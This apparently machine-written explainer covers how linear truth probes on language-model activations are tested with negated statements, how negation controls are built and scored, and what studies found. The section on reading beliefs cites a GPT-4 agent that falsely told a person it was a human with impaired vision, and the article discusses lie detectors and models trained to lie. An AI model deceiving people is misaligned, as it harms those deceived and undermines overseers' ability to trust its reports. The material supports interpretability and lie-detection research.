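# Negation, conjunction and other logical transformations as tests of what a concept probe tracks

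## What is a concept probe, and why test it on negated statements?

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether a concept applies to the text the model is processing. The concept may be grammatical, such as whether a noun is plural, or more abstract, such as whether a sentence is true. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the technique to studies from around 2015 that predicted grammatical properties of words from the vectors that earlier language-processing systems assigned to them. Much of the recent interest is in truth, because a probe that could tell which sentences a model treats as true would let people check the model without relying on what it writes.

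A probe that predicts a concept well may be detecting a different feature that happened to accompany the concept in the probe's training examples. Negated statements are an easy way to check for this. Adding "not" to a simple factual sentence reverses its truth value but keeps nearly all of its words, so the output of a probe that tracks truth should reverse too.

### Layers, tokens and activations

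Most language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position from the vector already there and those at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position.

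An activation is the vector that a model produces at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. If each word and the full stop in "The city of Paris is in France." is one token, the sentence has eight tokens and the model produces 256 activations for it, one per token at each layer. Probing requires access to these numbers, so most of the research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

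Of the 256 activations, most researchers have the probe read the one at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the model or later. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that they choose the last token because each position receives information only from positions before it. The activation at "Paris" cannot reflect the word "France", which comes later. The model has processed the whole claim only at the end of the sentence.

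Experiments also support this. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards "true". Copying had a large effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. It also had a large effect at the last word of the sentence and its full stop, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the statement there. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes cluster by word, so that all sentences ending in "China" lie together whether true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann compared the two positions in a different model and found that the choice made little difference.

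### Training and scoring a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, label them, run each one through the language model and save the activation at the chosen layer and token. The probe sees only the saved activations and the labels. Most truth probes are linear, meaning that they score an activation by its projection on a single direction. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a sentence is true is

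p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w is a vector of the same dimension as h. The dot product measures how far h lies from the average along w, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true sentences score high and false ones low, without changing the language model. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler method, which sets w to the mean activation of the true sentences minus that of the false ones. In either case, w is a candidate truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

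The probe then classifies sentences it did not see in training. Its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when scores above a threshold, usually 0.5, count as "true". If half the test sentences are true, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

The other common measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5.

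AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can miss errors that negation causes by shifting the scores. If the word "not" raised every score, so that true negated sentences scored 0.95 and false ones 0.8, the probe would classify all of them as true. Its accuracy would be 50% because the threshold would be in the wrong place, but its AUROC would be 1 because the scores would still separate true sentences from false ones.

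An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in a reasonably large test. Someone who knew about this inversion could reverse the ranking and have an excellent classifier, so the result is far more informative than the chance score of 0.5.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) evaluated a probe for falsification by AI agents that use software tools. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the cases when the threshold was set so that 1% of neutral turns raised a false alarm. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 56.8%.

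A high score is also less impressive if the probe could have achieved it without anything the model had learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four types of probe on its activations for true and false sentences about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real parameters all four probes scored 1.0, so they must be reading something the model acquired in training, though the result doesn't show what. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that researchers should compare every probe score with a floor, which is the score achievable from simple properties of the input. Some well-known claims about what language models represent hold up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explains the scores behind others.

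### Confounds

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose every cow in a training collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can succeed by using either the animal or the ground alone. New photographs from the same collection won't reveal which it uses, because both rules get all of them right. Photographs of cows on sand will, because a classifier that uses the ground will label them all camels.

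Negated statements are a useful test because a probe may have learned a confound, a feature that coincides with the concept in the training data and that a classifier can use in its place. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collect many cases of such shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They conclude that distinguishing the intended rule from the shortcut requires test data on which the two disagree, and that no amount of data resembling the training data is enough.

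Truth has many possible confounds. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that nearly coincide with it in the usual datasets, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, and being true while containing no negation. For simple sentences about places, an especially natural candidate is what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", as between Beijing and China. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and representing which names go together is very useful for that.

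### Four sentences about Paris

Association is whether the items named in a statement belong together, regardless of what the statement says about them. Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated, which is a matter of grammar and separate from whether it is true. Four sentences show how truth, polarity and association relate.

| Sentence | Truth | Polarity | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
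| Paris is in France. | true | affirmative | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | affirmative | no |
| Paris is not in France. | false | negated | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | true | negated | no |

In the two affirmative sentences, truth and association match exactly. In the two negated ones they are exactly opposed. The same relation can be put as a formula. Write +1 for true, affirmative and associated, and −1 for false, negated and not associated. Then

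truth = polarity × association.

When polarity is fixed at +1, truth and association are the same variable. A researcher who trains and tests a probe only on affirmative sentences of this form therefore cannot tell from its scores which of the two it has learned. Adding more cities would not help, because both explanations would fit every new case.

Some affirmative sentences can also separate truth from association. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, although Sydney and Australia are closely associated. But someone has to find such sentences one by one, whereas negation makes truth and association disagree for every sentence in the dataset by adding one word.

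Suppose a probe has an AUROC near 1 on affirmative sentences and is then run on negated ones without further training. If it tracks truth, it will score "Paris is not in Japan" high and "Paris is not in France" low, and its AUROC will stay near 1. If it tracks association, it will give the higher score to "Paris is not in France" because that sentence mentions Paris and France together. The sentence is false, so the AUROC will drop to near 0. The probe may also have done well on the affirmative sentences through some accident of the dataset unrelated to truth or association. If that accident has no counterpart among the negated sentences, the probe's scores there will be unrelated to truth, and its AUROC will be about 0.5.

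In practice, a linear probe can rely partly on truth and partly on association, which push its output in opposite directions on negated sentences. Its accuracy on those sentences can then fall anywhere from 0, where every label is inverted, to 1. If the two contributions balance, accuracy is near 0.5, so chance accuracy doesn't prove that the probe tracks something unrelated to either.

An inverted score also doesn't identify which cue a probe uses. If a probe gives each sentence the same score with and without "not", its AUROC on the negated versions is exactly one minus its AUROC on the originals, because every label flips and no score changes. This happens with any cue that adding "not" leaves unchanged. For example, if "China" occurred more often in the true affirmative sentences than in the false ones, a probe that relied on that word would also invert. The inversion shows that the probe's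 scores don't respond to negation. Association is the most likely reason in balanced data about cities, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

These predictions match what happens in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann reported the first failures on negated statements in 2023. Poulis and colleagues have since found AUROCs near 0 in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though performance is good again in the middle layers. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler trace the failures to two separate directions in activation space, a general one (t_G) and a polarity-sensitive one (t_P).

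### Reading beliefs and detecting lies

The distinction matters most to people who want to know what a model represents as true when its statements are unreliable. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent built on GPT-4 told a person that it was a human with impaired vision. The deception was evident from the agent's private reasoning, where it had written that it should not reveal it was a robot. A truth probe might reveal deception without such a record, by showing that the model's activations represent a statement as false while the model asserts it.

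A probe that tracks association would be worse than useless for detecting lies in denials. It would mark "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false, so it would label a lying model honest and an honest model a liar.

Researchers also use truth probes to judge how deeply a change has affected a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models implanted with false facts, using probes trained on true and false statements of general knowledge. The probes often classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they contradicted as false, much as if the model believed the new claims. That interpretation depends on what the probes track. Training a model on text that repeats a claim could also strengthen its association between the things the claim mentions, and a probe that tracks association would then give a similar result.

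How much a confound matters depends on what the probe is used for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. That is not enough for the strong hope, under which a detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence. The paper's results fall far short of the strong hope. Detectors based on activations or on the model's output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt induced the lying, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models that the researchers had trained to lie.

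## How is a good negation control built?

A negation control needs facts that the model knows, each written in an affirmative and a negated version that are otherwise as similar as possible. Marks and Tegmark built datasets for this purpose, following the negation tests of Levinstein and Herrmann, and several later studies reuse these datasets.

### From a list of cities to four kinds of sentence

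The first step in building a good negation control is to choose facts the model has learned. If a model has not learned where a town is, its activations cannot separate true from false statements about the town's location, with or without "not", so a probe's failure on those statements would not be evidence about negation. For their cities dataset, Marks and Tegmark took a list of world cities and kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries. They dropped city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list.

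*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measures knowledge directly. It counts a fact as known if the model gives the right answer within eight tokens of the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. By this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, knew 64 of 200 facts from CounterFact, which includes obscure facts such as the mother tongues of minor historical figures. This is a lower bound, because a model can know a fact and still continue the prompt differently. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of statements about well-known facts but only 0.854 on CounterFact, though the two sets also differ in subject matter.

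The next step is to put the facts into a template. Marks and Tegmark used "The city of [city] is in [country]" and wrote one true and one false statement for each city. They picked the false countries at random, with each country as likely to be picked as it was to appear in a true statement. China has many large cities, so if every country had been equally likely to be picked, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word.

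They then inserted "not" into every statement and reversed its label. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, so "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is true. The negated statements form a second dataset, neg_cities. Together, the two datasets contain four statements about each city, one for every combination of truth and polarity. In the versions Poulis and colleagues use, each dataset has 1,594 statements.

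A second pair of datasets, sp_en_trans and neg_sp_en_trans, covers Spanish-to-English translation. Half of the Spanish words are paired with their correct English meaning and half with a random wrong one, as in "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous cases by hand, which left 354 negated statements. Each word has only one affirmative statement and its negation, so the four combinations of true or false with affirmative or negated are balanced across the dataset but not for each word.

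The third pair, larger_than and smaller_than, reverses truth without "not". Each dataset has 1,980 statements, one for every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Because x and y always differ, exactly one of "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" is true. If they were equal, both statements would be false.

Bürger and colleagues later added four topics to cities and translations: chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors and a more varied set of general facts. They negated the statements in all six with "not", as *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes.

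If one of the four combinations of truth and negation is missing, a probe can use "not" itself as a clue to whether a sentence is true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate true claims and then make each one false by adding "not" ("Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit around the Sun"), changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. Because this procedure adds "not" only to false statements, a probe could do somewhat better by treating the word as a sign of falsehood. The gain is limited because the other two methods make claims false without adding "not", and Ying and colleagues wanted variety, not a test of polarity. A negation control needs true sentences with "not" as well as false ones.

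A control with several negation words has to balance them too. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) describes 12,000 sentence pairs with seven forms of negation, including "never", "doesn't" and "cannot". It groups the pairs by form within each template and draws the same number from each group.

All versions should also end in the same token, usually a full stop, and the probe should read the activation there. At layer 0 the model has only looked up a vector for each token. The vector for the full stop is the same in every sentence, so a probe that reads it should have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models. This small excess must come from the identity of the words.

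### Separating truth from probability

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. True statements are often more probable than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth may instead be detecting how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of each statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it.

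| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| cities | .85 |
| neg_cities | −.63 |
| sp_en_trans | .95 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −.89 |

Negation reverses the sign because it barely changes the model's predictions. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still rates "France" as the most probable country. The number of possible endings also contributes. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that only a few words can truthfully complete "A robin is a", while a huge number can complete "A robin is not a". Almost any country truthfully completes "Paris is not in", so even a model that handled negation perfectly would have to divide the probability among many countries.

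A probe that read only the probability of the text would do well on cities and rank most of neg_cities in reverse. A probe that ranks both correctly must be using something else. The test cannot distinguish a probe that reads probability from one that reads the association between the names, because "Paris is not in France" is a probable sentence and also pairs two associated names.

Marks and Tegmark built another dataset, called likely, to examine probability on its own. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. One passage breaks off in the middle of a market report on sweaters, another in a question about programming. These passages make no factual claim whose truth depends on the last token, so a probe trained to tell the two kinds apart learns about probability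 rather than truth.

When Marks and Tegmark ran these probes on true and false statements, the probes classified sp_en_trans accurately, as the correlation of .95 would suggest. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The below-chance scores on the negated datasets are what a probability detector should produce, and they show that such a detector cannot replace a truth probe. The change from fragments of web text to short sentences about cities could explain some of the poor performance, but that change alone would give scores around chance.

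However, a direction can evidently influence a model's judgements of truth without being a good classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged whether Spanish translations were correct. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one. A direction computed from the likely dataset, as the difference between the two mean activations, scored 0.70. The corresponding direction from cities and neg_cities together scored 0.85. They suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translation data may explain the likely direction's effect, but they leave the question open.

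### Other ways to reverse a statement's truth

"Not" is the usual choice, but every way of reversing truth changes something else as well.

| Method | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the predicate | Paris is not in France. | Polarity, length and the position of later tokens |
| A prefix | It is false that Paris is in France. | Polarity and the position of the whole claim; adds a word about truth |
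| An affix | The report is inaccurate. | The word's tokens, and sometimes the strength of the claim |
| An opposite | Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two. | One content word; no negation word |
| A content-word swap | Paris is in Japan. | One content word, and with it association and probability |

Negating a sentence can involve more than adding "not". In the translation data, "means" becomes "does not mean", which adds two words and alters the verb. Small additions can greatly change a model's output, as Kletz and colleagues found when they repeated an earlier test of BERT-large, an older language model that fills in missing words. The test pairs a sentence such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" with one about what she does like to do, leaving out the final verb. Filling the gap with "sail" would contradict the first sentence. BERT-large made that mistake in 3.3% of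 cases when the second sentence was of the form "She likes to ...", but in 96.3% when it also contained "does" and "really". If such words appeared only in the affirmative sentences or only in the negated ones, a researcher could easily mistake their effect for the effect of negation. Kletz and colleagues therefore changed only the negation in their own test, and ran a further control that added "very" in place of "not".

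A prefix such as "It is false that" or "It is not the case that" works with any statement and leaves the original wording intact. But it is long and rather unnatural, and the word "false" might affect a truth probe. The prefix can also make compound statements ambiguous. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), which is about turning formal mathematics into ordinary prose, gives the example "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". This can deny the whole conjunction or only its first half. If n is 9, the sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, so the researcher must choose a reading before labelling it. The paper recommends putting "not" in the predicate wherever possible.

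Affixes such as "un-" and "in-" are more natural but harder to apply by rule. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) collects 214 English negation cues, of which 167 are affixal. Most of these are rare. "Unable", the most common, accounts for about 10% of the affixal examples, whereas "not" makes up about 42% of the single-word ones. Spelling doesn't reliably identify negative affixes, since "atypical" and "attention" both begin with "a" but only "atypical" has a negative prefix. Replacing "not" with an affix can also change the meaning, because someone who is not happy isn't necessarily unhappy. Some sentences, such as "Paris is in France", can't be negated with an affix at all.

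A control can negate a statement without a negation word by replacing a word with its opposite. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) has a category for words that express negation as a pair although neither is negative alone. The replacement reliably reverses the statement's truth only when exactly one of the two words must apply, as with "odd" and "even" for whole numbers. "Hot" and "cold" don't meet this condition, because lukewarm water is neither.

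Vicidomini argues for swapping a content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", rather than adding "not". One reason is that "not" brings in a polarity signal, which would mix with the truth signal when one subtracts the false sentence's activation from the true one's. It also adds a token and shifts every later position, so the two sentences no longer match token by token and the subtraction cancels less of what they share. Vicidomini regards the two methods as complementary and studies polarity separately, with each fact in all four forms.

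These are good reasons to use swaps for finding a truth direction, but swaps can't replace the negation control. Both sentences about the Sun are affirmative, so a probe that tracks association would pass the swap test. The four-cell design therefore needs both swaps and negation.

### Scoring the result

A uniform shift in a probe's scores can lower its accuracy but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Such a shift arises if inserting "not" adds the same vector c to every activation. The score w · (h − μ) then becomes

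w · (h + c − μ) = w · (h − μ) + w · c.

If the dataset is balanced, the average activation of the negated statements is c higher than before, so subtracting that average removes the shift. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and train probes without a constant term because they are interested in the direction, not the threshold. Someone who wants to screen individual statements may have no balanced set to average over, so accuracy at the original threshold is also worth reporting.

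Shifts of this kind occur in practice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain sentences and applied it to sentences in chat format. The paper found that the format changed the offset of the scores but not the direction that separates true from false, so it reported the gap between scores instead of their absolute values.

Results below chance need to be reported as such, because changing the threshold or centring cannot repair an inversion. Bao and colleagues count a probe as generalising to negated statements if its AUROC exceeds 0.5. That criterion counts both 0.51 and 0.99 as successes, and both 0.49 and 0.01, a near-perfect inversion, as failures.

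Ying and colleagues report a less extreme case. They told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected and counted as lies. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Describing this only as a failure to generalise would leave out the likely reason, which is that the training labels were the reverse of factual truth.

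*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a probe can score below chance even when the model still represents the truth. It recommends applying one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its scores beside those of new probes trained in each condition. If the fixed probe inverts on negated statements and a new probe separates the true ones from the false ones well, the information is still in the activations, but the original direction no longer reads it correctly.

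Scores above chance should also be compared with a baseline, particularly when the researcher picks the best of many layers. Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, 200 times. With 45 pairs, the swapped labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588. A single direction scored 0.938 with the real labels, higher than in any of the random runs.

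### Splitting the data

Small paired datasets can also produce scores below chance when the probe has learned nothing about truth. Suppose the researcher pools the affirmative statements and randomly assigns 80% of them to training. "Baghdad is in Iraq" may end up in the training set and "Baghdad is in China" in the test set. A probe that has memorised "Baghdad" as a sign of truth will get the second sentence wrong. If a probe relies only on city names, it misclassifies the roughly 80% of test statements whose partners are in the training set and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 10%.

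Real probes are less crude than that, but they have enough parameters to memorise their training labels. Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 statements about cities, each represented by 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, when each example has more numbers than there are examples.

The remedy is to assign each fact, with all its versions, to either training or testing. Vicidomini never splits a pair. If all four versions of a fact stay together, every word in them occurs equally often in true and false statements, so no single word can predict truth in either the training or the test set. For example, "France" and "Japan" each appear in one true sentence and one false one, and "Paris" and "not" are also evenly divided between true and false sentences.

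That balance disappears if the probe trains only on the affirmative versions, as it does in the basic negation test, so country names can still bias the result. Suppose ten affirmative statements end in "Brazil", five true and five false. If all five true ones and three of the false ones go into training, the probe may learn to associate "Brazil" with truth, and the two left for testing are both false. Any accidental imbalance in the training set leaves the opposite imbalance in the test set. The researcher can prevent this by balancing each country in both the training and test sets, or by holding out whole countries.

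Keeping the training and test facts separate matters even when the training set is entirely affirmative and the test set entirely negated. Bao and colleagues use the same facts in both, which keeps the subject matter constant so that only the syntax differs. But a probe that had memorised the sentences about Paris and France as true would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. This error would look just like one caused by a general sensitivity to association. Testing on negated versions of facts that were absent from training rules out memorisation.

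## Do probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones?

In the experiment that started this line of research, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes almost entirely on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed, with accuracies mostly below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann were checking a design from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

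### A probe that worked across topics

Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a language model needs some record of whether a statement is true to predict what follows it. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. If the model keeps such a record, a classifier trained on its activations should be able to detect it.

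Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. It took the 4,096 numbers of one activation, passed them through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and output a value between 0 and 1. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. This lets the network combine features in ways that a projection on a single direction cannot, but it requires about 1.1 million adjustable weights.

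The training data consisted of 6,084 statements on six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612). For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled in templates from tables. They made true statements from an item's own entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by substituting another item's entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts, along with a false opposite for each. Two people checked these, and the 48 that either questioned were dropped.

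Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so a probe tested on animals couldn't do well by memorising which cities belong to which countries. At the best of the five layers they tried, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7B whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave only about 54% accuracy.

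Testing on a new topic exposes a confound specific to one topic, but not one shared by all of them. The six datasets contained very few negated statements, so truth was correlated with association in all of them. Azaria and Mitchell printed the probe's scores for a few extra sentences, including two negated ones. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct, and a probe that ignored the negation would have scored the sentences high. But a probe that took any negation as a sign of falsehood would also have scored them low.

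### The negated datasets

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, a model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They kept the probe's network architecture and added a seventh affirmative dataset, 10,000 statements about capitals supplied by Azaria and Mitchell. They read the activation at the last word, before the full stop, at layers 60, 56 and 52. For each dataset and layer they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged three. Picking the best of ten raises the scores slightly, so Levinstein and Herrmann's results are more usefully compared with each other than with Azaria and Mitchell's.

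They turned to negation for a philosophical reason. Formal theories of belief assign a degree of belief to every claim and to its negation. Anyone who wants to describe a model as having beliefs should therefore check that what the probe reads behaves sensibly when a claim is negated.

They negated some of the scientific facts to make a dataset called NegFacts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They did the same with statements about companies to make NegCompanies, which has 550 statements. About half the statements in each dataset are true.

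Levinstein and Herrmann then trained two sets of probes. For the first, they used only affirmative data and left out the topic being tested, so the training data for the NegFacts probes contained no scientific facts. For the second, they used all seven affirmative datasets and added the negated dataset on the other topic. The training data for the probes tested on NegFacts therefore included the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 labelled negations about companies.

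| Test set | Training data | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| NegFacts | Affirmative, other topics | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| NegFacts | All affirmative, plus NegCompanies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| NegCompanies | Affirmative, other topics | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
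| NegCompanies | All affirmative, plus NegFacts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

### Below chance with affirmative training

The affirmative-only probes scored below 50% on negated statements in five of six cases. Scores near 50% would have had many possible explanations. For example, a probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would mark every negated statement false and get about half of them right. A probe that scores 37% must be systematically wrong.

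The evidence for below-chance accuracy is stronger for facts than for companies. Random guesses on 550 statements would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of trials, so the 43.1% on NegCompanies is clearly below chance, the 46.0% is borderline, and the 55.5% is slightly above. The 37.3% on NegFacts would be more than three standard errors below chance even with only 200 statements. The five low scores are not independent, since they come from two sets of statements and three neighbouring layers of one model.

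The inversion is also far from complete. If negation had made no difference to the probes' outputs, those that scored 81% to 83% on Facts would have scored roughly 17% to 19% on NegFacts. They scored 37% to 41%, which is closer to chance than to a full reversal. Adding "doesn't" must have changed many of their answers, but they still got most of the negated statements wrong.

### Why the second set of probes is more troubling

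Probes trained only on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones because their training included no examples of negation. That can't explain why probes trained on both kinds of statement reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. If the activations contained an easily read truth feature that worked the same way for both kinds, mixed training should have favoured it, because relying on association would misclassify the negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from the low accuracy that the original probes had probably found "some other feature" that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth.

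Two details of the design make the result weaker evidence against probes than it seems. The 550 statements in NegCompanies made up only about 3% of the training data for the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on NegFacts, so a probe could have got all of them wrong and still fitted the other 97%. Training on the affirmative versions of the test facts may also have hurt more than it helped, since a probe that had memorised them would tend to get their negations wrong.

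Even so, a small amount of negated data raised all three accuracies on NegFacts, by 12 to 23 percentage points, and two of the three on NegCompanies, by about 17 points. None of the six remained below chance.

### Bad sentences or an overfitted probe?

Ambiguous test sentences could account for some of the weak results after mixed training, but they can't explain the 37% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann point to "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is not clearly true, and its negation is no clearer. Marks and Tegmark called the statements in both studies "confusing" and gave this as one way their own, simpler datasets differed. However, ambiguous sentences should also have lowered the scores on Facts, where the probes were right more than 80% of the time, and unclear labels push accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

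Another possibility is that the network, which had over a million weights, had overfitted its training set. Azaria and Mitchell had tested for this on OPT-6.7B by shuffling the true and false labels. The network then reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the correct labels. They took this to mean that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data completely. But they trained it for only five passes through the data, so the result is better evidence about that short training than about how much a network of that size could memorise. More direct evidence against overfitting is that the LLaMA 30B probes scored over 80% on scientific facts without having trained on any. What they had learned carried over to a new topic but failed when the sentences were negated.

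Bao and colleagues later compared the same type of network with three simpler probes and found that all four performed alike on the more capable models. They blamed inconsistency in the language model itself rather than the probing method.

### Did the model understand "not"?

If LLaMA 30B never computed that "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false, no probe could have read this from its activations. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent evidence of how well the model handled negation. It used a database of word meanings to generate 381,300 sentences, such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds", and tested whether various models could label each as true or false. Among sentences like these two, LLaMA 30B classified 84.7% of the affirmative ones and 29.5% of the negated ones correctly.

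LLaMA 30B was bad at this task with or without negation, so we can learn little from its answers about how it handled "not", even though the results above look like those of a model that ignores negation. García-Ferrero and colleagues also made versions with a wrong word substituted, such as "Bills are commonly part of human bodies", which makes the affirmative sentence false and the negated one true. Accuracy was then 30.2% on affirmative sentences and 68.8% on negated ones. A model that answered "True" about 70% of the time to almost any sentence, and somewhat more often to true affirmative ones, would produce all four accuracy figures.

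A model's activations can also separate true statements from false ones much better than its answers do. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested newer models on negated statements about geography. In two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The models' own answers scored 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, on a measure where 0 means no discrimination and a negative value means that the order is reversed. Bad answers from LLaMA 30B would therefore not prove that it did not represent the truth of negated statements.

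### Negation and truth stored separately

Experiments on encoder models, which process a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in missing words, show how a probe could find both negation and something like truth without finding the truth of negated statements. In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues studied RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BERTNOT, a version of BERT already trained to change its predictions when a sentence contains "not". For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all the tokens.

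The models clearly represented the word "not". A linear probe trained on 500 sentences could tell whether a sentence contained it with about 98% accuracy. When Singh and colleagues replaced "not" with an arbitrary three-letter string, the same probe's accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%, so it wasn't merely detecting an extra word.

The activations also reflected whether two sentences contradicted each other. Singh and colleagues joined "Germany is a member of NATO" to itself or its negation, and did the same with the negated sentence. Linear probes separated the contradictory pairs from the consistent ones with 90% to 98% accuracy. This doesn't require any information about NATO, because a pair is contradictory exactly when only one of its sentences contains "not".

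To test truth itself, they used all four combinations of true or false and affirmative or negated sentences, as in the sentences about Paris. One false affirmative was "Germany is a member of OPEC". They took the false endings from RoBERTa's predictions for the missing word, which kept them fairly plausible. The results for RoBERTa were as follows.

| Training statements | Linear probe: affirmative | Linear probe: negated | Neural network: affirmative | Neural network: negated |
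|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 affirmative | 82% | 23% | 85% | 19% |
| 7,000 negated | 21% | 81% | 19% | 86% |
| 7,000 of each | 68% | 66% | 85% | 85% |

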